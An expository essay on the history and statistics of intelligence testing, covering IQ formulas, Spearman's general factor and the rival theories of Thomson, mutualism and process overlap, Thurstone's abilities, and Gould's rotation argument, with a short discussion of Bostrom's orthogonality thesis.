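# Whether intelligence is a single general quality: IQ, the general factor and the orthogonality thesis

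## What is claimed when intelligence is called a single quality

Intelligence ordinarily means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have reported it as a single number, the intelligence quotient (IQ), which compares a person's result on a set of mental tests with the results of others the same age and sets the average at 100. They have disputed for almost as long whether this number measures one thing. Bostrom (2012) later added a philosophical claim, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. He pictured intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, meaning that an agent with any level of intelligence could have any goal. When psychologists and philosophers speak of "general intelligence", they may be making any of several claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

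### From a school test to a score

At the start of the twentieth century, French schools were sorting children into "normal" and "defective" and sending the second group to special schools or institutions. According to *Intelligence Testing*, a textbook chapter from Crump Lab, the psychologist Alfred Binet thought the sorting was arbitrary and open to bias, and worried that some normal children were being sent to institutions by mistake. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) described the scale that he and Théodore Simon had built to improve the sorting. It had thirty tests in rising order of difficulty. In the first, the examiner moved a lighted match and watched whether the child's eyes followed it. Later tests included putting five boxes in order of weight and drawing the holes that would appear in a folded and cut sheet of paper once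 it was opened. In the last, the child had to explain the difference between esteem and affection. Binet wanted the whole examination to take no more than twenty minutes. He meant it to assess only the child's present state, and left open whether a backward child could improve.

In 1908 Binet and Simon arranged the tests by age, which let an examiner assign each child a mental age: the age at which the average child does as well. A mental age of eight is good news about a child of six and bad news about a child of eleven, so the German psychologist William Stern proposed in 1912 to divide mental age by actual age. Stern, in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence* (1925), explained that he had wanted a figure that would stay the same for one child while the child's performance rose with the years. In Stern's version a normal child scores 1. Lewis Terman of Stanford University, who published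 an American revision of the scale in 1916, multiplied the result by 100:

IQ = 100 × mental age ÷ actual age

Take a girl of eight who gives 50 correct answers on some test, and suppose that ten-year-olds average 50. Her mental age is ten and her quotient is 100 × 10 ÷ 8 = 125. (The textbook chapter *Standardization and the Intelligence Quotient* uses the same pair of ages.)

Test makers later gave up the quotient, partly because it made little sense for adults. Their age keeps rising after their test performance levels off, so an average forty-year-old with a mental age of sixteen would have an IQ of 40. According to the test publisher RIOT IQ (2025), psychologists got round this for a time by counting every adult as sixteen. The same quotient also meant different things at different ages. With an IQ of 120, a five-year-old is one year ahead of her age and a twelve-year-old is nearly two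 and a half years ahead, and the two leads may not be equally rare.

The modern deviation score compares people only with others of their own age. It uses the average for that age and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average for the age) ÷ standard deviation for the age

Suppose that eight-year-olds average 40 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 8. The girl's 50 is 10 answers, or 1.25 standard deviations, above the average, so her IQ is 100 + 15 × 1.25, or about 119. If eight-year-olds differed less, with a standard deviation of 5, the same 50 answers would give her an IQ of 130. The deviation score measures where she stands among eight-year-olds, so if they all improved by ten answers and the publisher recomputed the average, every child would keep the same IQ.

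### Binet's warning and Boring's definition

Binet acknowledged at the outset that his scale did not, properly speaking, measure intelligence, because intellectual qualities "are not superposable". We can measure a table by laying a ruler along it repeatedly and counting the lengths, but we cannot lay one child's judgement against another's, or add two five-year-olds' minds to make a ten-year-old's. Binet called the resulting ordering of children a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences, and said that for practical needs it was equivalent to a measure.

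Stern later made a similar point about the steps of the scale. He thought it meaningless to ask whether children grow as much mentally between six and seven as between ten and eleven, since older children acquire new kinds of ability, such as the grasp of abstract concepts, as well as more of the old kinds.

Binet still believed that intelligence has a fundamental faculty, which he called judgement or good sense, and that the other faculties matter little compared with it. He also believed that a person can be strong in one ability and weak in another. He wrote that memory is independent of judgement, and described a backward girl who was developing a memory far greater than his own.

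The best-known definition from the period comes from the American psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test." Boring meant this as a narrow starting point, to be widened when observation allowed, though it sounds circular out of context. He regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word. The same article went well beyond this definition and reported that different mental tests draw on separate abilities but have a "common factor". Boring compared this factor to the power that drives a machine. Power and machine each need the other to do any work, and he thought that intelligence could likewise show itself only through some special ability.

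Boring also saw what could go wrong when people forgot how narrow the starting point was. According to the teaching site History Matters, the tests were first widely used in the First World War, when the American army examined its recruits. The army psychologists found an average adult mental age of about fourteen, and the public was alarmed at being "a nation of fourteen-year-olds". Boring replied that only intelligence as the tests test it stops growing in adolescence, while knowledge and skill presumably go on accumulating through adult life. Some of the army's competent surgeons had scored low. Stern similarly complained that American psychologists tended to treat the IQ as a formula for a person's whole mind. He accepted that the score was fairly stable. On the retests he reviewed, a child's IQ had only one chance in twenty of shifting by as much as 15 points. But a stable score need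 not reflect a single quality. Body weight is also fairly stable from month to month, and a great many things determine it.

### Three claims that can come apart

Physical fitness is a simpler example of one number standing for many performances. The journalist Walter Lippmann used it to criticize intelligence testers in *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), where he imagined a committee that has an hour to measure athletic ability. It chooses a sprint, a jump or two, throwing a ball at a target, tackling a dummy and a little golf. Champions generally do better than poor athletes at all of these, so the committee averages the results and announces that it has measured athletic ability. The committee might mean any of three things by this.

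The **correlation claim** is that people who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is 0 when two scores show no tendency to rise together and 1 when they rise in perfect step. Lippmann accepted that people who did well on one intelligence test usually did well on the next. The army's test for literate English speakers correlated at 0.80 with its test for everyone else, and at 0.72 with a pair of completion tests. Lippmann added that the tests were all much alike, so the figures might reflect only a knack for puzzles. Boring found that single tests within a battery, such as arithmetic and verbal relations, correlated less with each other than whole batteries did. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a finding psychologists call the positive manifold. They use the letter g, for general factor, for the one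 statistical variable that best summarises it.

The **single-cause claim** is that one underlying capacity produces those correlations. Good sprinters may also be good throwers because a strong heart helps with both, or because several separate things, such as muscle, training, youth and a decent diet, each help in many events. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer described the general case in *The Fundamental Intuition*, an essay for Cato Unbound (2007). Suppose that performance depends on two wholly unrelated abilities, h and i, and that every test draws on some mixture of the two. People with a lot of either ability will do better on all the tests.

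Two unrelated causes, h and i, can produce test scores that all correlate positively. Suppose the score on one test is 0.6h + 0.3i plus luck, and the score on another is 0.3h + 0.6i plus luck, where h, i and the luck on each test are all unrelated to one another, and h, i and the scores each have a standard deviation of 1. The two tests correlate at 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36, and two tests that both use the first formula correlate at 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45. This result depends on each test drawing on both causes, since a test of h alone and a test of i alone would correlate at zero. Turkheimer's example leaves open how many causes there are in human beings, but it proves that positive correlations alone cannot settle the question. In *A Century of Ability Testing*, a history of the field, Thorndike (1990) called testing a correlational enterprise in which causal inferences are "hazardous at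 best".

The **single-scale claim** is that any two minds, of whatever kind, can be ranked as more or less intelligent. It goes well beyond the single-cause claim. Suppose that one quality of the human heart explained why people who are good at one sport are good at others. That would not help rank a sprinter against a dolphin, because the dolphin's body works differently, the pattern found in people may not hold across species, and somebody would have to decide how much swimming counts against running. Lippmann (1922) noticed the difference in *The Mystery of the "A" Men*. He wrote that people have learned to isolate length whether they find it in soldiers, bricks or molecules, but that an intelligence test is not a foot rule of that sort. The single-scale claim requires a measure that applies to all kinds of minds as a foot rule applies to all kinds of objects.

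In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call the idea of such a ranking the linear model and reject it. They argue that IQ-style puzzle solving correlates at best with one particular kind of wider capacity in one species, so a machine's high score on an IQ test does not support the conclusions that a person's might. They also object that any overall score depends on how one divides up tasks and weights them, and that for each model that yields a precise score, another that is about as plausible will yield a very different one. The decathlon, for example, uses a points table to combine ten events into a total, and another table could give the gold medal to someone else. Anyone willing to fix the weights can produce a ranking, whether or not the events correlate; the disagreement is over whether any set of weights is correct independently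 of someone's choice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do grant that a chess program is narrower than a person on almost any plausible standard, so some comparisons between unlike minds are possible even without a complete ranking.

### Abilities and goals

All three claims are about how well a mind performs, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about what it wants. Bostrom claims that an agent at more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake. For example, a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

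Psychologists in the IQ tradition claim that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A large enough survey could refute this. Bostrom claims that intelligence and goals can vary independently. His claim is about which agents could exist, so a survey finding that high scorers were kinder than low scorers would not refute it as long as a highly intelligent and unkind agent remained possible. A person can consistently accept both claims, reject both, or accept only one.

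| | Ability and final goals can vary freely | Ability and final goals cannot vary freely |
|---|---|---|
| **Abilities go together** | There is one general capacity, and it can serve any aim. | There is one general capacity, and whoever has enough of it comes to want what is good. |
| **Abilities do not go together** | There are many separate skills, and any mixture of them can serve any aim. | There are many separate skills, and some bring aims with them: nobody could fully understand another's pain, for instance, without caring about it. |

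Terman ranked children by a single number and tied that number to conduct, but he does not belong in the top right-hand cell, which requires the stronger claim that intelligence changes what an agent wants for its own sake. According to the introduction to his 1916 work in the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology, he argued that people of low intelligence are prone to crime because they lack self-restraint and judge the consequences of their acts poorly. Poor judgement of consequences is a failure of ability, and a thief who does not foresee prison may want the same things as his law-abiding neighbour. Terman's view, even if it were correct, would link intelligence to behaviour but not to final goals, so Bostrom could accept it.

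Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument against the linear model does not by itself undermine the orthogonality thesis either. Bostrom's word "level" suggests a scale on which minds rank higher or lower, and anyone who denies that such a scale exists will object to the word. But they could still restate the thesis in terms of an ability profile, a list of how well a system does on each kind of task, and say that more or less any profile could be combined with more or less any final goal.

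## The general factor in test scores and what could produce it

Turkheimer's two unrelated abilities can make every pair of tests correlate positively, so positive correlations alone don't show that there is a single cause. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman looked at the sizes of the correlations as well as their signs. He found a pattern that one common factor would produce, which he took as evidence for a single cause. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether anything else would produce it too.

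### Spearman's schoolchildren

Spearman wanted to know whether children who did well at school could also tell apart tones, lights and weights more finely than others. At one preparatory school he had the pupils' standing in four subjects, a ranking of their musical talent and the results of a test of pitch. They correlated as follows:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
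| **Classics** | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| **French** | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| **English** | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| **Pitch** | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. With the subjects in this order, the correlations also almost always get smaller along each row and down each column. Classics, for example, correlates more strongly than English does with French, mathematics, pitch and music. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy and thought it was far too regular to be due to chance.

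Spearman also knew that school marks contain error. A child may be tired on the day of the examination, for example, and such errors pull the correlation between two sets of marks below the correlation between the abilities themselves. To correct for this, he divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of two others, the correlation between repeated measurements of the first ability and the same correlation for the second. He tested the method by having a man and a woman shoot several times at the same series of numbered bands on a target, and treating their hits as inaccurate measurements of the bands. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at only 0.52. But the man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, so the corrected figure is 0.52 ÷ √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, as it should be given that both aimed at the same bands.

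Spearman then applied the same formula to whole groups of abilities. Among 24 children at a village school, what three rankings of intelligence had in common correlated at about 1 with what the three senses had in common, and he concluded that the two were the same thing. This result is weak, because the sample is tiny and the formula raised the correlation to about 1 from an observed 0.38. He got a different result for Latin and French, even though the two school subjects are closely related. The element common to two Latin exercises overlapped by only 74 percent with the element common to two French ones, so the Latin pair shared something that the French pair lacked.

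Spearman concluded that correlations between dissimilar subjects come entirely from "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)." He declined to say what this function was, and he allowed that there might be more than one.

### One factor and four tests

Spearman's idea can be written as a simple model. Put every score on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

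score on a test = loading × g + a part specific to that test

The specific part covers skills that only this test needs, along with luck. In the model, g and all the specific parts are unrelated to one another, so two tests can vary together only through g. Their correlation is the product of their loadings. For four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, this gives:

| | Test B (0.8) | Test C (0.7) | Test D (0.6) |
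|---|---|---|---|
| **Test A (0.9)** | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| **Test B (0.8)** | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| **Test C (0.7)** | | | 0.42 |

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in its scores that g accounts for. Here the shares are 81, 64, 49 and 36 percent.

Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56. All three products are 0.3024, because each is the product of the same four loadings. Spearman later tested his theory by calculating the differences between such products, called tetrad differences, throughout a table of correlations and checking whether they were near zero.

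This condition is stricter than requiring positive correlations, and the correlations produced by Turkheimer's two abilities don't meet it. Tests with the same mixture of h and i correlated at 0.45 and tests with different mixtures at 0.36, so with two tests of each mixture, one of the tetrad differences is 0.45² − 0.36², or about 0.07, rather than zero.

Spearman's school table gives a mixed result. For classics, English, pitch and music, 0.66 × 0.51 − 0.63 × 0.54 is −0.004, or almost zero. For French, mathematics, pitch and music, 0.65 × 0.51 − 0.57 × 0.45 is 0.075, about as large as in the example with two abilities. Sampling error could explain some of this. But Turkheimer argued in his Cato Unbound essay that a single dimension has never been enough to account for a broad set of ability tests, in Spearman's data or anyone's since.

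### The case for g

Most psychologists who believe in g accept that one factor is not enough, and place others beneath it. In 1993 the American psychologist John Carroll published a survey of earlier factor-analytic studies that arranged abilities in three layers, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones above them and g at the top. The broad abilities correlate with one another and include fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which they have learned. Louis Thurstone and Howard Gardner preferred to work with separate abilities, but *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), written for the centenary of Spearman's paper, reported wide consensus on a hierarchy with his factor at the top. It added that the more specific abilities improve on predictions made from g alone.

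Researchers usually measure how much g accounts for with the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures more of people's differences than any other. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the human evidence before turning to AI systems, and gives the typical share as 40 to 60 percent. The same calculation on the made-up table of four tests gives about 67 percent, so scores on real test batteries are less strongly correlated than in that example. Still, one number that captures half the differences on a dozen unlike tests is a good summary.

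The general factor is also stable. Krakauer cites a 2004 study by Wendy Johnson and colleagues, which found that the g factors from independently designed test batteries correlated above 0.95. If g depended on which puzzles a publisher happened to include, different batteries should have produced different factors. According to an article in The Psychologist, about half of the variation in people's scores is stable between the ages of 11 and about 80.

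The pattern also does not seem to be limited to Western countries. In 2019, Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham gathered 97 sets of test results from 31 non-Western countries. In 71 of them, the first analysis produced a single factor. Most of the others produced several factors with a single higher-level factor above them.

The last part of the case is that scores on tests of general ability predict how far people go in education, how well they do their jobs and how healthy they are. Personnel psychologists long put the correlation between general ability and job performance at about 0.5, after adjusting for the fact that employers only see how well the applicants they hired perform. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that many of these adjustments were too large, and lowered the estimate to about 0.3. This reduces the share of variation in job performance that general ability accounts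 for, which is the square of the correlation, from about 25 percent to about 9. A correlation of 0.3 is still useful to an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants, though it is a weak guide to how any one of them will perform.

### A summary or a cause

All of this could be true if g were only a good summary of test scores, but the single-cause claim is that g also causes them. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, explained the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. If we carry a box of cheap thermometers from place to place and analyse their readings, we will find one strong factor, temperature, which is real and makes the readings rise and fall. An economic index also sums up many figures that tend to move together, but the index is high because companies prosper, not the other way round.

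On the thermometer view, something in a person raises or lowers their scores on all the tests. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, described g theory this way, with general intelligence as a stable trait that gives rise to test scores but can't be observed directly. Spearman came to think of this trait as mental energy. Later candidates include the speed of mental processing, working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), brain size and the efficiency of nerve cells. Many of these correlate with test scores, but psychologists have not agreed that any one of them is the single cause.

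On the index view, g may not correspond to anything we could find. Turkheimer compared it to longitude, and wrote that it would be a mistake to look for the Greenwich Meridian at the bottom of the North Atlantic. We need two lines to place a town on a two-dimensional map, but we can draw them in any direction. Statisticians likewise choose to draw the first axis through a set of test scores where it captures as much of the variation as possible, and every set of correlated tests has such an axis.

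The longitude comparison describes the mathematics accurately, but it does not rule out a single cause. An axis chosen for convenience may still line up with a real cause, as it does in the box of thermometers. A critic of the single-cause claim therefore has to show that something else could plausibly produce the same scores, and psychologists have developed three main proposals for what that could be.

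### Thomson's dice

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to make the first of these proposals. If we throw ten dice and then rethrow five of them, the two totals will correlate at 0.5 over many repetitions, because half the dice are common to both. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used this effect to simulate a school class taking ten tests. He used 145 dice to represent the causes of performance. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each. The other 36 counted towards several tests, but never more than five, so no die acted as a general factor. One pair of tests used 20 and 21 dice and had 5 in common, which gives an expected correlation of 5 ÷ √(20 × 21), or 0.24.

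Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times, once for each imaginary pupil, and treated the totals as marks. The marks formed a hierarchy like Spearman's. Spearman's criterion at the time should equal 1 if there is a general factor. For the dice it averaged 1.04, and a stricter version averaged 1.01. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand pupils even to begin to distinguish his dice from a set with a real general factor. He wrote that, as far as the mathematics went, the existence of general ability was "an entirely open question," and he did not claim to have refuted Spearman.

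Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice to get this result. Thomson agreed that the arrangement was not random, but replied that Spearman's method was supposed to detect such arrangements and had failed to. He later dropped the arrangement. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) sets out and attacks Thomson's mature theory, in which the mind contains many small independent elements that he called bonds. They might be inherited traits, pieces of knowledge or habits of thought. Each test draws on a random selection of them, and some tests draw on more than others.

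Suppose there are 100 elements, all equally important, and that tests A, B, C and D draw on 81, 64, 49 and 36 of them. If each selection is random, we should expect 64 percent of A's elements to be among B's, which is 0.64 × 81, or about 52 shared elements. The expected correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

51.84 ÷ √(81 × 64) = 51.84 ÷ 72 = 0.72

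Tests C and D should share 0.49 × 36, or 17.64, elements, so their expected correlation is 17.64 ÷ √(49 × 36), or 0.42. In general, the expected correlation is the square root of the product of the two fractions. For the four tests, this gives 0.72, 0.63, 0.54, 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, the same six correlations that Spearman's model gave for loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The correlations from any actual draw would differ from these by a few hundredths, and with thousands of elements the differences would be close to zero.

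Agreement between different batteries does not help to choose between the two theories either. If two batteries each contain ten tests, and each test draws on a random half of the elements, the total scores should correlate at about 0.91. Removing the part specific to each test would bring the correlation close to 1. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, concluded that Thomson's model and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

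Tredoux defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson had only divided g into pieces. Thomson assumed that any of his elements could help with any test, so each element is already a small piece of general ability. The arithmetic partly supports this, because a person's total over all 100 elements correlates with the four tests at exactly 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, just as g does in Spearman's model. Tredoux also points out that Thomson never explained why some tests draw on more of the mind than others, or how the elements would divide up a problem and combine their results. Adding more elements would not obviously help with a hard problem that has many dependent steps.

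But a total is different from a single capacity, because two people can have the same total with no strengths in common. Suppose each element is either present or absent, and one person has only the first fifty while another has only the last fifty. They would expect similar scores on a broad battery of tests, but we would not find any one thing in their brains that made them equally intelligent.

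Thomson's theory has other difficulties. If g reflects how much of the mind a test draws on, narrow tests should have low loadings, but some have high ones. Eysenck (1987) used such findings against Thomson, including the link between intelligence and reaction times on very simple tasks. He and Arthur Jensen also noted that some tests with little apparent overlap correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage also sometimes destroys one specific skill, whereas damage to elements that many tests draw on should lower many scores. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) doubted that all the findings behind these criticisms are robust. They also thought that some sampling is unavoidable, since nobody has built a test that draws on only one mental process.

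Tests that each measured a single element would help decide the question, because they would be uncorrelated if Thomson was right and correlated if every mental process depends on one underlying capacity. Until psychologists can build such tests, Thomson's theory is hard to refute, and Jensen complained that it was too vague to be directly falsifiable. Thomson himself wrote in Spearman's obituary in 1947 that there probably is a general factor of intelligence, but he removed similar concessions from the last edition of his textbook in 1951.

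### Abilities that help one another grow

The second proposal, mutualism, is that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others to develop, whereas Thomson's elements do not affect one another. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, which in turn helps the child work out the meanings of more words.

van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, took the idea from ecology. If we measured the water quality, plants and animals of many lakes, we might find that lakes which do well on one measure do well on the others. An ecologist would not have to conclude that good lakes have more of some general lake quality, since clean water helps plants, plants help fish, and so on. The authors borrowed an equation for species that benefit one another and applied it to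 mental abilities:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's present level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. Growth starts at a rate set by aᵢ and slows as the ability nears Kᵢ, the limit it would reach on its own. The second part adds the help from the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The limits differ from person to person and can be affected by both genes and environment. In the basic model, the values of Mᵢⱼ are the same for everyone.

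Growth stops when the right-hand side reaches zero. Dividing through by aᵢxᵢ and rearranging then gives

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

The final level of an ability is its own limit plus what the other abilities add to it. The main simulation has 16 abilities, with limits averaging 3, and each ability adds 0.05 times its own level to each of the others. If all of a person's limits are exactly 3, every ability ends at 12, because 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. If one limit is 4 instead, that ability ends at about 13.1, and the other fifteen also end slightly higher, at about 12.2 each.

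This is enough to produce the positive manifold. Solving the equation for all 16 abilities together gives

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) ÷ 1.05

The sum is the same for all of a person's abilities, so it makes them correlate. If the limits are unrelated to one another and vary equally, any two final abilities correlate at 1.04 ÷ 2.04, or 0.51. The authors simulated 1,000 people and found correlations close to 0.5, which a one-factor model fitted well. When they removed the mutual help, the correlations fell to around zero. When they replaced the help with limits that correlated at 0.5, as a believer in g might expect, the results looked much the same as with mutual help.

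The result does not depend on every ability helping every other equally. The correlations stayed positive on the whole even when about a fifth of the influences were harmful, as when practising one skill takes time from another. When help was stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, the model produced four group factors with a general factor above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy. But the model works only if the help is weak enough. With 16 abilities, help of 0.07 between every pair would make them grow forever, because each would receive more than it gave up.

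The sum of the limits predicts how well a person does overall, so a defender of g could reply that this sum is just g again. Van der Maas and colleagues considered this objection and answered that one person may owe a high sum to an excellent memory, another to language and a third to having no weak points. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, who support the theory, concluded from it that g is an index with no causal role and that looking for it in the genes or the brain is useless. The title takes up Boring's old definition of intelligence, which they seriously endorsed.

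Mutualism, unlike a single-cause theory, implies that being ahead in one ability should speed up growth in another. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested this on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A model in which each ability influences the other fitted the data better than one in which a general factor drives both, and better than investment theory, in which reasoning speeds up growth in knowledge but not the other way round. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged six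 to eight. They also showed, using simulated data sets of similar size, that their method could identify which of the rival theories had generated the data nearly every time.

These are the best results for any of the alternatives to g, because a risky prediction from the theory came true twice. They still don't show that vocabulary causes reasoning to grow. Nobody assigned the children to learn more words, so something that neither test measured, such as a bookish home, might have produced both the early vocabulary and the later gains. The results also cover only two abilities, which is too few to make a positive manifold. An experiment that raised one ability and then followed the others would be more convincing, but skills acquired in training usually spread only weakly and to closely related tasks. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that the model works with only weak influences between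 abilities. In the simulation with 16 abilities, raising the limit on one ability helped each of the others only about a sixth as much as it helped that ability.

Gilles Gignac, a defender of g, has argued that if correlations build up as abilities strengthen one another, they should be lower in small children, but he found the general factor to be about equally strong from the age of three. A supporter of the model could reply that most of the strengthening happens before then, but would need evidence from infants. Nancy Bayley reported in 1949 that test performance in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with performance at 18, which fits the model, but tests for infants may simply measure different things from tests for adults. Gignac also thought it unlikely that a web of mutual influences would mimic a single factor so neatly. This objection is less serious, because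 equal influences produce exactly the correlations of a one-factor model with equal loadings.

### A shared bottleneck

In 2016 the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revived Thomson's sampling idea with a more specific account of the mental processes involved. Their process overlap theory distinguishes processes specific to one domain, such as handling words or shapes, from executive processes, which direct attention in many domains. Executive processes include keeping track of new information, holding back a wrong response, and switching between tasks. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) states the theory's central claim that no single process is required by every item on every test, and so there is no general ability. According to the theory, tests correlate because the processes they require overlap.

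Thomson treated all his elements alike, but Kovacs and Conway hold that tests draw on executive processes much more often than on specific ones. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* (2023) explains this difference. Kovacs and Conway also think that executive processes act as a bottleneck. Suppose that solving a verbal puzzle requires one verbal process and one executive process, and both must work. If someone's verbal process works 90 percent of the time and their executive process works 50 percent of the time, they will solve 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent, of the puzzles. If their spatial process also works 90 percent of the time, they will solve 45 percent of spatial puzzles too. Improving the executive process to 90 percent would raise their success on both kinds to 81 percent.

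This gives Kovacs and Conway an answer to one of the objections to Thomson. A narrow test can have a high loading if it makes heavy demands on executive processes, even if it involves little else. Their theory also predicts that loadings depend on these demands rather than on the variety of skills in a test. It further predicts higher correlations among people with weak executive processes, which limit them on every test, than among people with strong ones, whose results depend more on their specific skills. Confirming this last prediction would not distinguish the theory from mutualism, from which van der Maas and colleagues derived a similar effect.

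A more direct test is to measure the executive processes and see whether they explain what intelligence tests have in common. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, reanalysed an earlier study with tasks for three of them: inhibition, switching between tasks, and clearing out-of-date information from working memory. General processing speed was moderately related to the factor common to tests of fluid intelligence. Once they separated out speed, the three executive processes had only small and inconsistent correlations with that factor. This is a problem for Kovacs and Conway, because the processes they rely on seem less closely related to the common factor than speed, which is one of the traditional candidates for a single cause. They could reply that laboratory tasks measure executive processes badly, and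 that may be true, but a theory that names the processes behind g needs some way of measuring them.

Defenders of g can also say that a bottleneck affecting nearly every test is a general ability under another name. This reply is stronger the fewer executive processes there are and the more closely they correlate. If there were only one, Kovacs and Conway would have found Spearman's factor. But if several vary independently, two people could be equally limited by weaknesses in different processes, and improving one process would help only on the tests that use it.

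The three proposals can also be true together. In a 2017 paper, van der Maas and colleagues combined them in a network where abilities help one another grow, each test draws on several abilities, and some abilities have more influence than others. They suggested that working memory is one of the most influential abilities. Its correlation with g could be close to 1 in such a network, so a nearly perfect correlation between g and a measurable process would not prove that the process alone produces the positive correlations among test scores.

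## Theories of several intelligences and how they fared

Thomson, van der Maas, and Kovacs and Conway all accepted that mental tests correlate and looked for an explanation other than g. Other psychologists started from the differences between abilities and drew up lists of separate intelligences. Some lists divide up what ordinary intelligence tests already measure, while others add abilities that the tests leave out, such as musical skill or knowing how to handle a difficult boss.

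### Thurstone's primary abilities

Louis Thurstone of the University of Chicago published the first influential list of separate mental abilities in *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938). He gave 56 tests to 240 students and looked for groups of tests whose scores correlated more closely with each other than with the rest. He identified seven main abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. Word fluency is how quickly someone can think of words of a certain kind, such as those beginning with a given letter. Thurstone kept it separate from verbal comprehension because a person with a large vocabulary may still be slow at it.

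Thurstone reported in 1938 that the mental abilities he tested were largely uncorrelated, which seemed to leave nothing for g to explain. But he had tested university students, who had all done well enough at school to be admitted. When people in a group differ little in general ability, the correlations between their specific abilities will be low even if g is real, just as height hardly predicts success among professional basketball players.

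Carroll (1995) adds, in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, that Thurstone suspected almost from the start that the abilities on his list might correlate, but in 1938 he lacked good methods for handling correlated factors. A colleague had also warned him that putting too many innovations in one publication would reduce its impact. When Thurstone and his wife Thelma studied eighth graders in 1941, the abilities did correlate. He accepted a general factor above them, and his list survived as a list of correlated abilities.

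### Gould and the disappearing factor

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that Thurstone had nonetheless exposed a basic mistake. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), a history of attempts to rank people by intellect, he accused Spearman and his successors of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. He argued that they had calculated an axis through a set of test scores and then treated it as an object in the brain that people have more or less of.

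Gould's main argument was mathematical. Suppose we have two vocabulary tests and two tests of rotating shapes in the mind. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.68 and tests of different kinds at 0.32. We can describe these results with either of two pairs of uncorrelated axes:

| | General axis | Contrast axis | Verbal axis | Spatial axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each vocabulary test** | 0.707 | 0.424 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
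| **Each shapes test** | 0.707 | −0.424 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

We get the correlation between two tests by multiplying their loadings on each axis and adding the results. For a vocabulary test and a shapes test, the first pair of axes gives 0.707 × 0.707 − 0.424 × 0.424, or 0.32. The second pair gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. The first pair consists of a strong general factor and a smaller factor for being better with words than with shapes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces these with a verbal ability and a spatial ability and, in Gould's words, "g has disappeared." Since both pairs reproduce the correlations equally well, Gould asked how g could be a real entity.

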